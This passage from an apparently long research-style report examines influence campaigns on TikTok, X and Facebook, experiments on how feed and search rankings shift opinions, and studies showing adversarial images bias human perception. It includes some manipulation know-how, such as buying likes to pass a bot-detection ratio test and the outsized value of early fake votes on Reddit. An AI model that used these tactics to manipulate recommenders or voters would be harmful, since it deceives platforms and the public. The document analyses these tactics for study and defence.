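3. In the month before the vote, marketing agencies paid hundreds of influencers with 10,000 to 50,000 followers each to post promotional videos. One backer, Bogdan Peșchir, allegedly also sent influencers nearly a million euros in TikTok "gifts", tokens that can be exchanged for money.
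4. The fake accounts boosted the videos.

The second step also makes the campaign harder to detect. If supporters edit each video before posting it, the copies differ and some of the accounts are real.

In the two months before the vote, Georgescu gained 646,000 followers and 7.2 million likes. Some of those must have come from fake accounts, but only TikTok can say how many. The influencers are the most likely source of real reach. Even 100 of them would have 1 million to 5 million followers combined, with some people counted more than once, and Romania has about 8.5 million TikTok users. The recommender could also have shown their videos to people who don't follow them.

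BFMI says the campaign converted manufactured popularity into real popularity, which "evidently led to voter conversion". But Georgescu's following and his vote rose together, as they also would have if he were becoming popular for other reasons. The May 2025 rerun offers a rough comparison. The authorities had barred Georgescu from running, and local monitors found coordinated fake activity on a much smaller scale. Even so, the far-right candidate George Simion came first in the opening round and won 46% in the runoff, which he lost to Nicușor Dan. A large nationalist vote therefore existed without manipulation on the earlier scale, although the 2024 campaign could have won over some of the people who later voted for Simion.

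TikTok's version differs from that of Romanian intelligence. The company reported a network of 27,217 accounts that worked through a seller of fake engagement and posted comments supporting Georgescu and the far-right party AUR. Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026) dates this network to December 2024, after the first round. Either the accounts were active too late to help Georgescu win that round, or December is when TikTok removed them. TikTok also said it had removed six covert networks aimed at Romanians during 2024, according to Știrile ProTV's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok după alegerile din România*. These figures don't measure how many voters the networks reached.

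The European Commission, which can demand internal data from TikTok, opened a case on 17 December 2024. Gândul's *TikTok riscă o amendă uriașă după alegerile prezidențiale din România* reports that it is examining whether TikTok's recommender left elections open to artificial amplification, coordinated manipulation and automated accounts. The Commission was still requesting information from the company in October 2026, and Veridica's *Breaking Fake News* reported in November that the outcome was pending. On 6 November 2026 the Commission issued a preliminary finding against TikTok's recommender, but its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* concerns repeated exposure to videos about sadness and body image, not elections.

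### Fake followers and quiet followers

Similar activity continued in Romania after the election. Voinea, Hassan and Adamescu (2026), in *The government crisis and manipulation on TikTok*, analysed viral political videos from when the government was collapsing. Between 1 April and 11 May 2026, the videos they monitored received 101.9 million views. One anonymous account, which first posted in March, received 32 million views in less than two months. The phrase "Călin Georgescu President", with slight variations, appeared in 17,268 comments from 9,399 accounts. On the most-viewed video, 510 of 659 comments were exact copies of comments on other videos.

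Several of these signs could also come from real people. The researchers report that 53.1% of the followers of 49 suspicious accounts had never posted a video, but many people use TikTok only to watch. Real people also leave the same row of heart emojis under many videos, and a slogan that 9,399 accounts each post about twice could come from enthusiastic supporters. The timing of the posts is stronger evidence. Groups of anonymous accounts kept almost the same daily posting hours for five months, and one pair posted within half an hour of each other in 44% of cases. This suggests that the same people or the same software ran several accounts.

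Voinea and colleagues believe that fake followers, views and comments push a video past a threshold, after which TikTok's algorithm shows it to real users. They call this "a plausible scenario". This is the most important step in their argument, because 101.9 million views would represent a much smaller real audience if bots had produced 90% of them rather than 10%. Testing this step would require TikTok's records of who saw each video and whether TikTok had recommended it to them.

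BFMI's researchers, working with the monitoring company Sensika, used a simple test for bought views. They divided a video's total likes, comments and shares by its views, and treated anything above 3% as normal for TikTok and anything below 1% as highly suspicious. The Klobuchar video on X would fail, at 0.0013%. But the NATO researchers' advertisements, whose views were probably real, would fail too, because their likes came to only 0.1% of their views. A campaign can pass the test by buying likes. To bring the Klobuchar video up to 3%, its operators would have needed about 4,660 fake reactions, and the NATO team bought far more than that for €252.

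### Paid by the view

In 2026, some campaigns paid people abroad to post for them. *US political campaigns tap Indian bot networks to influence voters*, a New York Times report by Myers, describes at least three dozen videos that supported Haley Stevens in Michigan's Democratic primary for the US Senate. They showed people on the street praising her and talking about the cost of living. The videos got millions of views across X, Facebook, Threads and Instagram. Most of the accounts that posted them were in India, and their owners earned $1 to $5 per thousand views. Similar efforts appeared in the Los Angeles mayoral primary, the race for governor of California and a drive to get Black voters to the polls in Ohio.

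Ayush Jain, who ran one of the accounts from Mumbai, told Myers that he earned about $15 on each of 40 posts. At the reported rates, each post would have had between 3,000 and 15,000 views. The number of those viewers who could vote in Michigan is unknown.

Paying posters by the view also gives them a reason to fake views. At the NATO team's price, a thousand fake views on X cost about six euro cents, so a poster who earned at least $1 for them would get back more than ten times what they spent. Nothing in Myers's report suggests that Jain or the others did this. When view counts determine a poster's pay, they are a weak measure of how many people saw a post unless the buyer checks them independently.

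Stevens lost the 4 August primary to Abdul El-Sayed, although the result was closer than polls had predicted. The result is weak evidence of the videos' effect, because they may have gained her votes even though she lost, and polls often miss the margin for other reasons. The source of the money is unknown, and Myers found no proof that Stevens's campaign had any part in the videos.

### When the recommender supplies the audience

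The clearest evidence of large reach comes from Facebook. In September 2021, MIT Technology Review published an internal report that Jeff Allen, then a data scientist at Facebook, had written in October 2019. Allen found that pages run by troll farms, groups that produce posts in bulk under false identities, were reaching about 140 million Americans a month. About 75% of those people had never followed any of the pages. They saw the posts because Facebook's recommender put the posts in their feeds.

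Many of the pages came from Kosovo and North Macedonia, and some of the largest targeted Christian or Black Americans. They used engagement bait, which resembles clickbait more than an adversarial example. They reposted material that had already done well elsewhere, so they could tell what people would react to without knowing how the recommender worked.

Allen could measure both the pages' reach and the share that came from recommendations because he had Facebook's own records. Outsiders would have seen only follower numbers and reactions to posts, and could not have known that three-quarters of the audience had never followed the pages. The 140 million includes anyone who had at least one post in their feed during the month, whether or not they read it, and Allen's figures don't measure how the posts affected anyone's opinions. The report is seven years old, and Facebook said in 2021 that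 it had since set up teams and policies to deal with such networks.

Reach from a recommender is harder to sustain than reach from fake accounts, because it depends on people continuing to react. But recommender reach costs a campaign almost nothing per viewer, and it doesn't disappear when the platform deletes bots.

### Networks that move between elections

Some operators reuse the same accounts in country after country. Prompt Media's *România, exemplul european al manipulării electorale prin platforme digitale* (2026) summarises a report by Alliance4Europe, a group that tracks influence operations. During the Dutch election of October 2025, researchers found more than 550 fake accounts on X that had published over 23,000 posts in support of far-right parties. At least 225 of the accounts were linked to operators in Nigeria. The accounts then turned to Hungary's election in April 2026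 and to Sweden's, where the network had grown to 8,505 accounts by August.

Alliance4Europe estimates that X removed less than 1% of the accounts the group had previously identified, compared with 82% in the NATO experiment and 80% in the Matryoshka case. Differences between the samples probably explain much of the gap. The NATO team's accounts delivered purchased likes in bulk, and a journalist had drawn X's attention to some of the Matryoshka accounts. Accounts that write posts in the local language may be harder to recognise, or X may not have acted on the list. A single removal rate therefore can't show how well a platform deals with fake accounts.

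The newest campaigns may depend less on the recommender. Cyabra, an Israeli company that analysed bots for the NATO report, found that fake accounts increasingly comment beneath posts by journalists, influencers and politicians. These comments reach people who came to read the original post, so the fake accounts need few followers. Of 3,622 profiles that discussed Russian drones entering Polish airspace in September 2025, Cyabra classed 22% as fake. This figure doesn't measure how many readers saw or believed their comments.

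### Has any campaign used gradients?

The campaigns above relied on fake accounts, money, copied logos and other people's audiences. The closest example to a crafted input is in DFRLab's *Cross-platform, multilingual Russian operations promote pro-Kremlin content* (2025), which describes the Russian operations Doppelganger and Operation Undercut. On TikTok, at least 24 accounts posted hundreds of videos that drew millions of views, often using AI-generated narration and content masking to avoid detection by moderators. DFRLab doesn't claim that these alterations raised the videos' ranking scores or were calculated from a model's gradients.

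How much this absence tells us depends on how likely researchers would have been to notice. Let p be the probability, before looking, that campaigns use gradient-crafted inputs, and d the probability that researchers would have found them if so. If they find nothing, the probability becomes

p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − p·d)

Suppose p is 20%. If researchers would catch nine campaigns in ten, finding none lowers p to about 2%. If they would catch only one in twenty, finding none lowers it to about 19%.

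The value of d is probably low for hidden changes to pixels. Outside researchers find campaigns through account ages, posting times, repeated captions and stolen logos. An altered image has none of these signs, and to recognise it researchers would need the original or access to the platform's model. Platforms could look for such images more easily because they have the uploaded files and the models' scores. But they have little reason to publish what they find, and some publish very little about manipulation of any kind. In the NATO team's assessment, X had released no enforcement report during the experiment, and Meta reported fake-account removals for Facebook but not for Instagram. TikTok was the only platform that answered the team's questions, but it too faced preliminary findings from the European Commission, in October 2025, over researchers' access to public data (Ora de Sibiu, *Comisia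 Europeană acuză TikTok că feedul For You afectează sănătatea mintală*, 2026).

The evidence is better for Matryoshka, whose operators seem to have been unable to get their videos recommended. If they had a reliable way to make X's recommender promote the videos, real people should have liked and reposted them, and the operators would have had little need for views that appeared within an hour and then stopped. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a campaign whose posts spread widely, because outsiders can't tell whether the posts rose through fake engagement, appealing content or a hidden change to the image.

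## How much do changed rankings and false popularity move people?

Changed rankings reliably move people's attention, but they move political opinions much less. In experiments on real feeds, shifts in opinion ranged from undetectable to about 0.12 standard deviations, which is enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Some laboratory studies of search results found far larger effects, though mostly on people who knew very little about the candidates.

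Most experiments on feeds changed how a platform ranks everything, but an attacker changes the rank of only a few items, so the results need some interpretation before they count as evidence about attacks.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, users of X could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed only posts from accounts they followed, newest first. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran an experiment on the two feeds without X's help. They randomly assigned active users in the United States to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 76% had used the algorithmic feed before the experiment and 24% the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the effects of both turning the algorithm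 on for people who had avoided it and turning it off for people who were used to it.

The table compares people who switched feeds with people who kept their old one. The figures are differences in percentage points.

| Outcome | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
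| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four changes after turning the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none after turning it off were. With so many survey questions, a few differences will look significant by chance, so Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policy and current news into one index. Turning the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. Turning it off moved the index by 0.02, an estimate precise enough to rule out a full return to earlier views. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or their affective polarization, the gap between how warmly they feel towards their own party and towards the other one.

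The researchers asked participants to run a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in their algorithmic and chronological feeds. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. The difference was larger for news organizations, whose posts made up 11.3% of the algorithmic feed and 26.7% of the chronological one. Posts from political activists made up 27.3% of the algorithmic feed and 21.5% of the chronological one. We can't tell which of these differences changed people's views.

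People who got the algorithm also began to follow conservative activists, which may explain why turning it off did so little. A chronological feed still shows posts from every account a person follows. After the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm than in those of people who had stayed off it. An attacker could benefit in the same way, because once people follow an account, its posts reach them without further manipulation of the ranking.

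The result for turning the algorithm on is based on about 1,200 people. It seems to come from Republicans and independents, but the sample is too small to test this reliably. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated than the other participants. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the contrast between the effects of turning the algorithm on and off, but the two groups may differ in unmeasured ways. X has since rewritten its ranking system, so the direction of the effect may be different today.

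### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

During the 2020 US election campaign, Meta and a group of academics altered the Facebook and Instagram feeds of people who had agreed to take part, mostly by removing something they were used to. The best-known experiment, described in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one for three months. People spent less time on both platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Their polarization, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

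The other experiments had similar results.

| What changed | Participants | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reshared posts on Facebook | More than 20,000 | 3 months | Less political news seen, no significant change in polarization |
| Fewer posts from politically like-minded sources on Facebook | About 23,000 | 3 months | A third less exposure, no measurable change in 8 attitudes |
| No access to the account | 19,857 on Facebook, 15,585 on Instagram | 6 weeks | No significant change in polarization or turnout |
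| No political advertisements | 36,906 on Facebook, 25,925 on Instagram | 6 weeks | No detectable change in knowledge, polarization, turnout or views of candidates |
| No posts from sources that repeatedly published falsehoods | Nearly 16,000 | 3 months | No measurable change in 10 outcomes on each platform |

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) ran the test of like-minded sources, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. In *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, Iyer (2023) describes the tests of removing reshared posts and of deactivating accounts.

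A null result tells us more when the estimate is precise. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, in *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, ruled out effects larger than 0.043 standard deviations on knowledge, polarization, participation and belief in the legitimacy of the election. Affective polarization in the United States has grown by about 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978, so the experiment would probably have detected an effect as large as two years of that growth.

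In the studies of Meta and X, turning the algorithm off did not change political attitudes or affective polarization on any of the three platforms. The experiment that did find an effect on X turned the algorithm on for people who had been using the platform without it, which the Meta studies did not test.

Leaving social media altogether may affect people more than changing the order of posts. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who left Facebook became less polarized. In the 2020 version, those who left reported fewer votes for Trump on balance, but the difference missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

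### The dispute over the Meta studies

Guess and colleagues reported that untrustworthy sources made up a 40.9% smaller share of the algorithmic feed than of the chronological one. Many readers took this to mean that Facebook's algorithm protects people from misinformation. But Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to its algorithm around the election to make false claims about voter fraud less visible. These changes altered the control group's feed partway through the experiment, and Guess and colleagues had not reported them. In separate Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% during this period.

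For every 100 units of untrustworthy content in the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed had 59, a reduction of 41%. If emergency measures had cut the algorithmic figure by 24% for the whole experiment, it would have been roughly 59 ÷ 0.76, or about 78, without them, and the algorithm's own reduction would have been 22%. Since the measures applied for only part of the three months, the algorithm's own reduction was probably between 22% and 41%.

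This correction affects the claim about exposure more than the claim about attitudes. With the ordinary algorithm, the two feeds would have differed less in how much untrustworthy content they showed, so there is even less reason to expect that content to have caused a difference in opinions. But the emergency measures may have changed other things, and Meta has not published what most of them did or when they took effect. Bagchi and colleagues also warn that a company could make itself look better by changing its algorithm while researchers are studying it.

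A second complaint is that the studies were not independent enough of Meta. The academics had the final say over the text and took no money from Meta, but Meta helped to choose the questions and ran the interventions on its own systems. Michael Wagner, the project's appointed observer, judged the studies rigorous but called the arrangement "independence by permission".

*Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) has a different limitation, which is that its experiment changed users' feeds only slightly. In *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (UTS, 2026), the researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu calculates that the experiment removed about three of the 250 posts that a Facebook user viewed each day. Meta also counted a source as untrustworthy only after fact-checkers had caught it twice, so a campaign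 that keeps changing accounts could escape the count. Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States in April 2025, so the same experiment would no longer be possible there.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

Researchers can also change the rank of only one kind of post, which is closer to what an attacker does. Piccardi and colleagues, in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), did this with a browser extension that reordered people's X feeds as they loaded. In one experiment, the extension moved down posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices. In another, it moved them up.

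The experiments ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 people. People who saw fewer hostile posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, affective polarization in the United States usually takes three years to change by about this much.

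The effect is small for any one person, and the researchers did not test how long it lasted or whether it changed any votes. Negative emotions changed while people were using the feed but not in the survey afterwards. Reordering the feed had no measurable effect on how much people used X or how often they liked or reshared posts. A platform that monitored only engagement might not notice an attacker doing something similar.

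This experiment found an effect on affective polarization, but the one that turned X's entire algorithm on or off did not. The difference may come from the year, the sample or how the researchers measured attitudes. Or a change aimed at one kind of post may have more effect than one that affects many kinds at once.

### What TikTok recommends to artificial accounts

Some studies measure only what a recommender shows. In a sock-puppet audit, researchers run artificial accounts and record what the platform recommends to them. A team led by Hazem Ibrahim and Yasir Zaki of New York University Abu Dhabi audited TikTok this way before the 2024 US presidential election, and *Nature* published the results in 2026.

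The researchers trained each account by having it watch videos that favoured one party, then recorded what TikTok recommended next. In an early version of the paper, they reported 323 experiments over 27 weeks, which collected more than 394,000 recommended videos from accounts that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Accounts trained on Republican videos received 11.8% more recommendations that matched their politics than accounts trained on Democratic videos. The Democratic accounts received 7.5% more videos from the opposing side than the Republican accounts.

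TikTok objected that artificial accounts don't reflect how real people use the app. This is a fair objection to claims about what the average user saw, because real people follow friends, skip videos and watch things unrelated to politics. It is a weaker objection to the comparison between the parties, since the researchers treated both kinds of account alike. Even so, the unequal recommendations may not come from a political preference in the algorithm. If Republican videos held viewers' attention longer, a recommender that predicts watching time would favour them without any information about politics.

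The audit had no human viewers, so it can't show whether the recommendations changed anyone's opinion. The Meta experiments changed what real people saw, often by a lot, and still found no change in attitudes.

### Position, votes and invented popularity

People pay more attention to whatever is at the top. Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of the site's "popular" feed, ten posts at a time, and asked them to pick one to three posts they would like to read. Different people saw the same posts in different positions. Posts in the lower half had about 40% lower odds of selection than the top post. People picked the top post about 36% of the time and a post in the lower half about 23% of the time, so the fall in actual selections was closer to a third. Only 27 of the 585 participants said position had influenced their choices.

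Position did not significantly affect how relevant, misleading or well made participants rated the posts. A higher rank therefore won a post more readers but did not make it more believable, so an attacker who raises a false story's rank still depends on the story itself to persuade readers.

Fake votes can influence people as well as algorithms. In 2013, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor reported an experiment on a social news site in which they gave randomly chosen new comments a single fake vote. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, most of them left alone for comparison. The first person to see a comment with a fake upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it too, and these comments' final ratings were 25% higher on average. Fake downvotes had no lasting effect, because other readers compensated with extra upvotes. This suggests that promoting a comment with false votes is easier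 than demoting one. The effect of fake upvotes also varied by topic, appearing in discussions of politics, for example, but not economics.

Chan and colleagues also hid the vote counts from half of their participants and found no detectable difference in which posts people picked. This is weak evidence against an effect, because their estimate of how showing the counts changes the odds of selection ranges from a 23% decrease to a 63% increase. All their posts had also already reached the "popular" feed, where one more vote matters little, whereas Muchnik's team added its vote when a comment had no others.

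On a site that ranks by votes, an early fake vote matters twice, because it influences readers and also raises the post's position. Reddit once published its code, and its formula for a post with a positive score was

hotness = log₁₀(upvotes − downvotes) + t ÷ 45,000

where t is the time of posting in seconds. Because of the logarithm, going from a score of 1 to 10 adds as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Nine fake upvotes on a new post are therefore worth the same as 9,000 on a popular one, and either is worth 45,000 seconds, or 12.5 hours, of freshness. Reddit has since closed its code and may have changed the formula.

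Carman and colleagues tested vote manipulation on Reddit in 2018. They found that boosting the scores of some political and non-political threads could make the threads more visible, but they did not measure whether people who saw them changed their minds.

In the most informative test of false popularity, Salganik and Watts built an online music market where 12,207 people could listen to and download songs by unknown bands while seeing how often others had downloaded them. In some versions of the market, the researchers inverted the chart, so that the most downloaded song appeared to be the least downloaded and vice versa. Most songs then became popular if they seemed popular and stayed unpopular if they seemed unpopular, but the very best songs recovered over time. People also downloaded fewer songs overall when the chart was false, perhaps because it led them to songs they didn't like.

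Listeners are easy to manipulate when a song is obscure, because they have no earlier opinion of the band and lose nothing by following the crowd. Voters, however, usually know something about a well-known politician. The closest political equivalent to an obscure song would be a newcomer or an unfamiliar local issue, since many people would have little to go on except how popular it seemed.

### The search engine manipulation effect

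The largest effects of ranking on political choices come from experiments with search results. In 2015, Epstein and Robertson reported five randomized experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. In the early experiments, Americans read short descriptions of the two main candidates in Australia's 2010 election, then spent up to 15 minutes using a mock search engine. Everyone could read the same pages, but some people saw pages favouring one candidate first, and others saw pages favouring the opponent first.

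Epstein and Robertson measured what they called vote manipulation power:

VMP = (supporters after − supporters before) ÷ supporters before

where "supporters" means people who said they would vote for the candidate whom the ranking favoured. If 50 of 100 undecided people support that candidate before the search and 60 do afterwards, VMP is 20%. The researchers concluded that biased rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more. Most participants did not notice the bias, especially when the researchers put one page for the other side near the top. In a later replication, a team that included both of them found a shift of 39.0%, almost the same as the 37.1% in one of the original experiments.

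The effect on an election would be smaller than the VMP percentage suggests. Suppose that 10% of a million voters are undecided and split evenly between two candidates, and that all of them use a search engine with a biased ranking. A VMP of 20% raises the favoured candidate from 50,000 to 60,000 votes among this group and lowers the opponent from 50,000 to 40,000. The gap between the candidates changes by 20,000 votes, or 2% of the total. That would still decide many elections, but the 2% figure assumes that every undecided voter uses the manipulated results.

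Critics mainly question whether the laboratory resembles an election. The American participants had little reason to hold any view on Australian politicians, and the search results were almost their only source of information. They also stated their preferences immediately afterwards, before the effect could fade or an opposing campaign could reach them. The experiment with voters in India during the 2014 election was more realistic and produced a smaller shift, but the researchers still controlled the entire list of results.

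Epstein later estimated that bias in Google's results had shifted at least 2.6 million votes to Hillary Clinton in 2016. When Donald Trump repeated a larger figure in 2019, Clinton replied that the study had included only 21 undecided voters. A more basic weakness is that the estimate applied a laboratory effect to the electorate without measuring any votes. The experiments are good evidence that the order of results can influence people who have little other information, but they don't show that Google used it this way.

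An outsider has much less control over rankings than the researchers had. Rewording three pages so that they enter the top ten, as in the earlier school phone example, would change the balance of a results page without putting every favourable page first. The researchers didn't test such a partial bias, so its effect could be anywhere from negligible to nearly as large as the effects they measured.

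### Does a whole algorithm's effect limit what an outsider can do?

Some people conclude from the Meta studies that outside manipulation can't matter much. They reason that if replacing the whole algorithm leaves opinions unchanged, an outsider who changes the rank of a few posts must have an even smaller effect.

The argument fails when an algorithm pushes people in opposite directions at once. If all its changes pushed the same way, no single change could have a larger effect than the total. But suppose the algorithm adds ten posts for candidate A and ten for candidate B to somebody's feed, and each post moves that person by 0.01 towards its candidate. The total effect is zero. An attacker who adds three posts for A moves the same person by 0.03, which is more than the entire algorithm does.

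Real feeds have some of this balance. Compared with the chronological feed, X's algorithm raised the share of posts from liberal activists by 3.1 percentage points and from conservative activists by 2.8. Piccardi's experiment also fits, since moving only hostile posts changed how people felt about the other party, while switching the whole feed in the X experiment did not. A one-sided change within an algorithm can therefore have a larger effect than the algorithm as a whole.

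An outsider's effect need not be large. Piccardi and colleagues could move every hostile post in a person's feed for ten days, while an attacker would usually have only a few posts in some people's feeds. For such a small change, the test of untrustworthy sources may be a better guide than any comparison with a whole algorithm. It removed about three posts a day for three months, and none of its outcomes changed. If adding three false posts a day has roughly the opposite effect of removing them, a campaign on that scale should not change the average person's beliefs enough for surveys to detect.

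However, an attacker doesn't have to reach the average person. About 23% of Facebook accounts received nearly 80% of the content from untrustworthy sources. Among the most exposed 2.5%, about 60% of the political and social posts they saw from pages and groups came from such sources. Beliefs didn't change measurably among heavy consumers either, but the estimates for them are less precise. These people have probably heard the claims before, so they may not be the easiest to persuade, even if they are the easiest to reach. Undecided voters would be a more useful target, but an attacker would have to find them.

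The choice of contest matters more. Allcott and colleagues estimate that 1,000 views of a presidential advertisement on Facebook gained the party that placed it 0.35 net votes, where winning over an opponent's supporter counts as two because the opponent loses a vote and the party gains one. The estimate is not significantly different from zero (95% confidence interval about −0.04 to 0.75). The hypothetical attack described earlier changed 700 votes among 140,000 viewers, or 1,400 net votes if they all came from the opponent. At the estimated rate for advertisements, it would gain about 49 net votes, or about 105 at the top of the interval.

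Effects this small matter only in very close elections. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. Gaining 537 net votes would take about 1.5 million views by voters in that state at the measured rate, or about 720,000 at the top of the interval. A large campaign could reach either figure, but both are based on open advertisements that parties showed mostly to their own supporters, often to ask for money. Allcott and colleagues expect advertisements to have larger effects in less polarized elections with less media coverage, where voters know less about the candidates.

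A false story spread in the last two days before a vote could help an attacker because there is little time for anyone to correct it or for its effect to fade. But most people have made up their minds by then, and Allcott and colleagues suggest that advertising may do more earlier in a campaign. None of the feed experiments varied the timing of a message, so they don't show whether late or early messages work better.

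The experiments may also miss effects that spread from person to person. Researchers usually change the feeds of individuals and leave everyone else's alone, so a participant with a chronological feed still sees posts from friends whose reading the algorithm has shaped. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) instead models a whole debate at once. In its analysis, a chronological feed made the debate less segregated, because users' attention spread more evenly over the leading accounts they already followed. This doesn't contradict the finding that individual attitudes stayed the same, but it shows that a ranking can change who engages with whom in ways that a survey of individuals would not pick up.

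Even a perfect match between experiment and attack would leave a statistical problem. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ between two groups' vote shares, researchers need roughly this many people in each group:

n = 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ δ²

where p is the share of the vote. With p at 50% and δ at a tenth of a percentage point, n is 4 million. Information about how people voted before can reduce the number, but the largest experiment in the table had 36,906 participants. A null result from a study of that size can't rule out an effect big enough to decide a very close race.

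An attacker also cannot know in advance which races will be that close. Pre-election polls typically miss the final margin by several percentage points, so an attacker could use them to identify a group of competitive contests but not the one that a few hundred votes will decide. The attacker would have to spread the effort over many contests, and in most of them the extra votes would not change the result.

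## Can adversarial images influence people directly?

Images crafted to mislead neural networks can also bias people's judgements. When the changes are subtle, the bias is only a few percentage points, and researchers have measured it with simple questions, such as which of two pictures looks more like a cat. Still, the finding suggests a way to manipulate people without first making a recommender or an assistant go wrong, as the attacks described so far do. Someone would still have to get the images in front of people.

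### Pictures shown for 63 milliseconds

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, treated the brain as a black-box target because nobody can compute gradients through it. They used ten image-recognition networks as surrogates and relied on the attacks transferring to people. They also added a layer in front of each network that blurs the outer parts of a picture, as the eye does. Each pixel could change by up to 32 on a scale from 0 to 255. Viewers could notice the changes, but with unlimited time to look, they generally still saw the same thing in the picture.

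The 38 participants had much less time than that. Each trial went as follows:

1. A cross appeared in the middle of the screen for half a second to a second, to fix the participant's gaze.
2. The picture appeared for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions.
3. Ten random high-contrast patterns, called masks, followed for 20 milliseconds each and cut short the viewer's processing of the picture.
4. The participant pressed one of two buttons, for example "cat" or "dog".

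In some trials, neither answer was right. For example, the picture might show an aeroplane that the researchers had altered so that the networks would classify it as a dog. If the alteration had no effect on people, they would choose "dog" 50% of the time. They chose the targeted answer significantly more often than that in all three groups of pictures (cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, broccoli and cabbage). The bias was significant when people answered quickly but not when they answered slowly.

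In the other trials, one answer was right, and the researchers compared the altered picture with a control that had the same alteration turned upside down. The control has the same amount of noise but hardly affects the networks. Across the three groups, accuracy was lower with the real alteration than with the control in 61 of 91 results.

Elsayed and colleagues show the size of these shifts only in graphs. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for an experiment with the same design and group sizes, apparently using the same data. The real alteration raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the control (95% confidence interval). Cohen's d was 0.66, a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation.

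In a version of the cat and dog test without a time limit, people still made errors on 13.5% of altered pictures, compared with 8.9% of controls. Veerabadran and colleagues concede that large alterations may cover up parts of the animal that people need to see, which could explain part of the effect.

Elsayed and colleagues speculate that somebody could affect an election by altering a politician's photo to make them look unusually trustworthy or untrustworthy. Their experiment did not test this, since it used images of animals and vegetables.

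### Guessing what the machine saw

People can also often guess what a network mistook an image for. Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed 200 people 48 patterns that a network had classified as familiar objects, such as a bagel or a pinwheel. For each pattern, participants chose which of two labels was the network's; the other was drawn at random from the same set. They were right 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and 98% of participants did better than chance.

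The task was harder when all 48 labels were on the screen at once. The network's label was then among the five most popular human choices for 63% of the patterns, compared with about 10% expected by chance. The results were similar when the researchers asked "What is this?" instead of asking people to think like a machine.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, dispute how far people and neural networks agree when classifying adversarial images. They found that agreement varied widely between people and between images, and attribute much of it to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. When they controlled the choice of images and labels, agreement fell to near chance.

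For the question of manipulation, the task participants were given matters more than the dispute. Someone who guesses that a machine would call an orange blob a bagel hasn't mistaken the blob for a bagel. In another of Zhou and Firestone's experiments, participants saw altered handwritten digits and had to choose a digit other than the one they saw. Most people again picked the network's answer more often than chance would predict, but they did so because the rules excluded their own answer.

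### Subtle changes with no time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues tested whether small changes to a picture affect people who can look at it for as long as they want. An altered picture of an omelette still looks like an omelette, so they showed participants two altered versions of the same picture and asked which looked more like, say, a cat, instead of asking what it was. Participants had almost nothing else to go on, so even a weak influence could show up in their answers. Each of the three main experiments had about 390 participants, and the limit on the change to each pixel ranged from 2 to 16.

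| The two versions | Question | Choices in the predicted direction, above the 50% expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| A cat altered to seem more like a cat to the networks, and one altered to seem less like a cat | Which is more cat-like? | 3 to 5 points |
| An omelette altered towards "cat", and one with the same alteration mirrored | Which is more cat-like? | 5 to 7 points |
| A picture altered towards "cat", and one altered towards "truck" | Which is more cat-like? Or: which is more truck-like? | 5 to 7 points |

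The third experiment is the most convincing because people answered differently about the same pair of pictures depending on the question. People who merely preferred the sharper or less noisy picture would have chosen it both times.

Even alterations with a limit of 2, which are practically invisible, had a statistically significant effect. In the third experiment, people chose the predicted picture on 52% of trials at that limit, compared with 85.3% for a neural network that the researchers hadn't used to craft the pictures. If we assume that the alteration decides some answers and the rest are random guesses, it decided about 4 in 100 of people's answers and about 71 in 100 of the network's. When people had to say what a single altered picture showed, they made few errors, even at a limit of 16.

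### Larger changes and more robust networks

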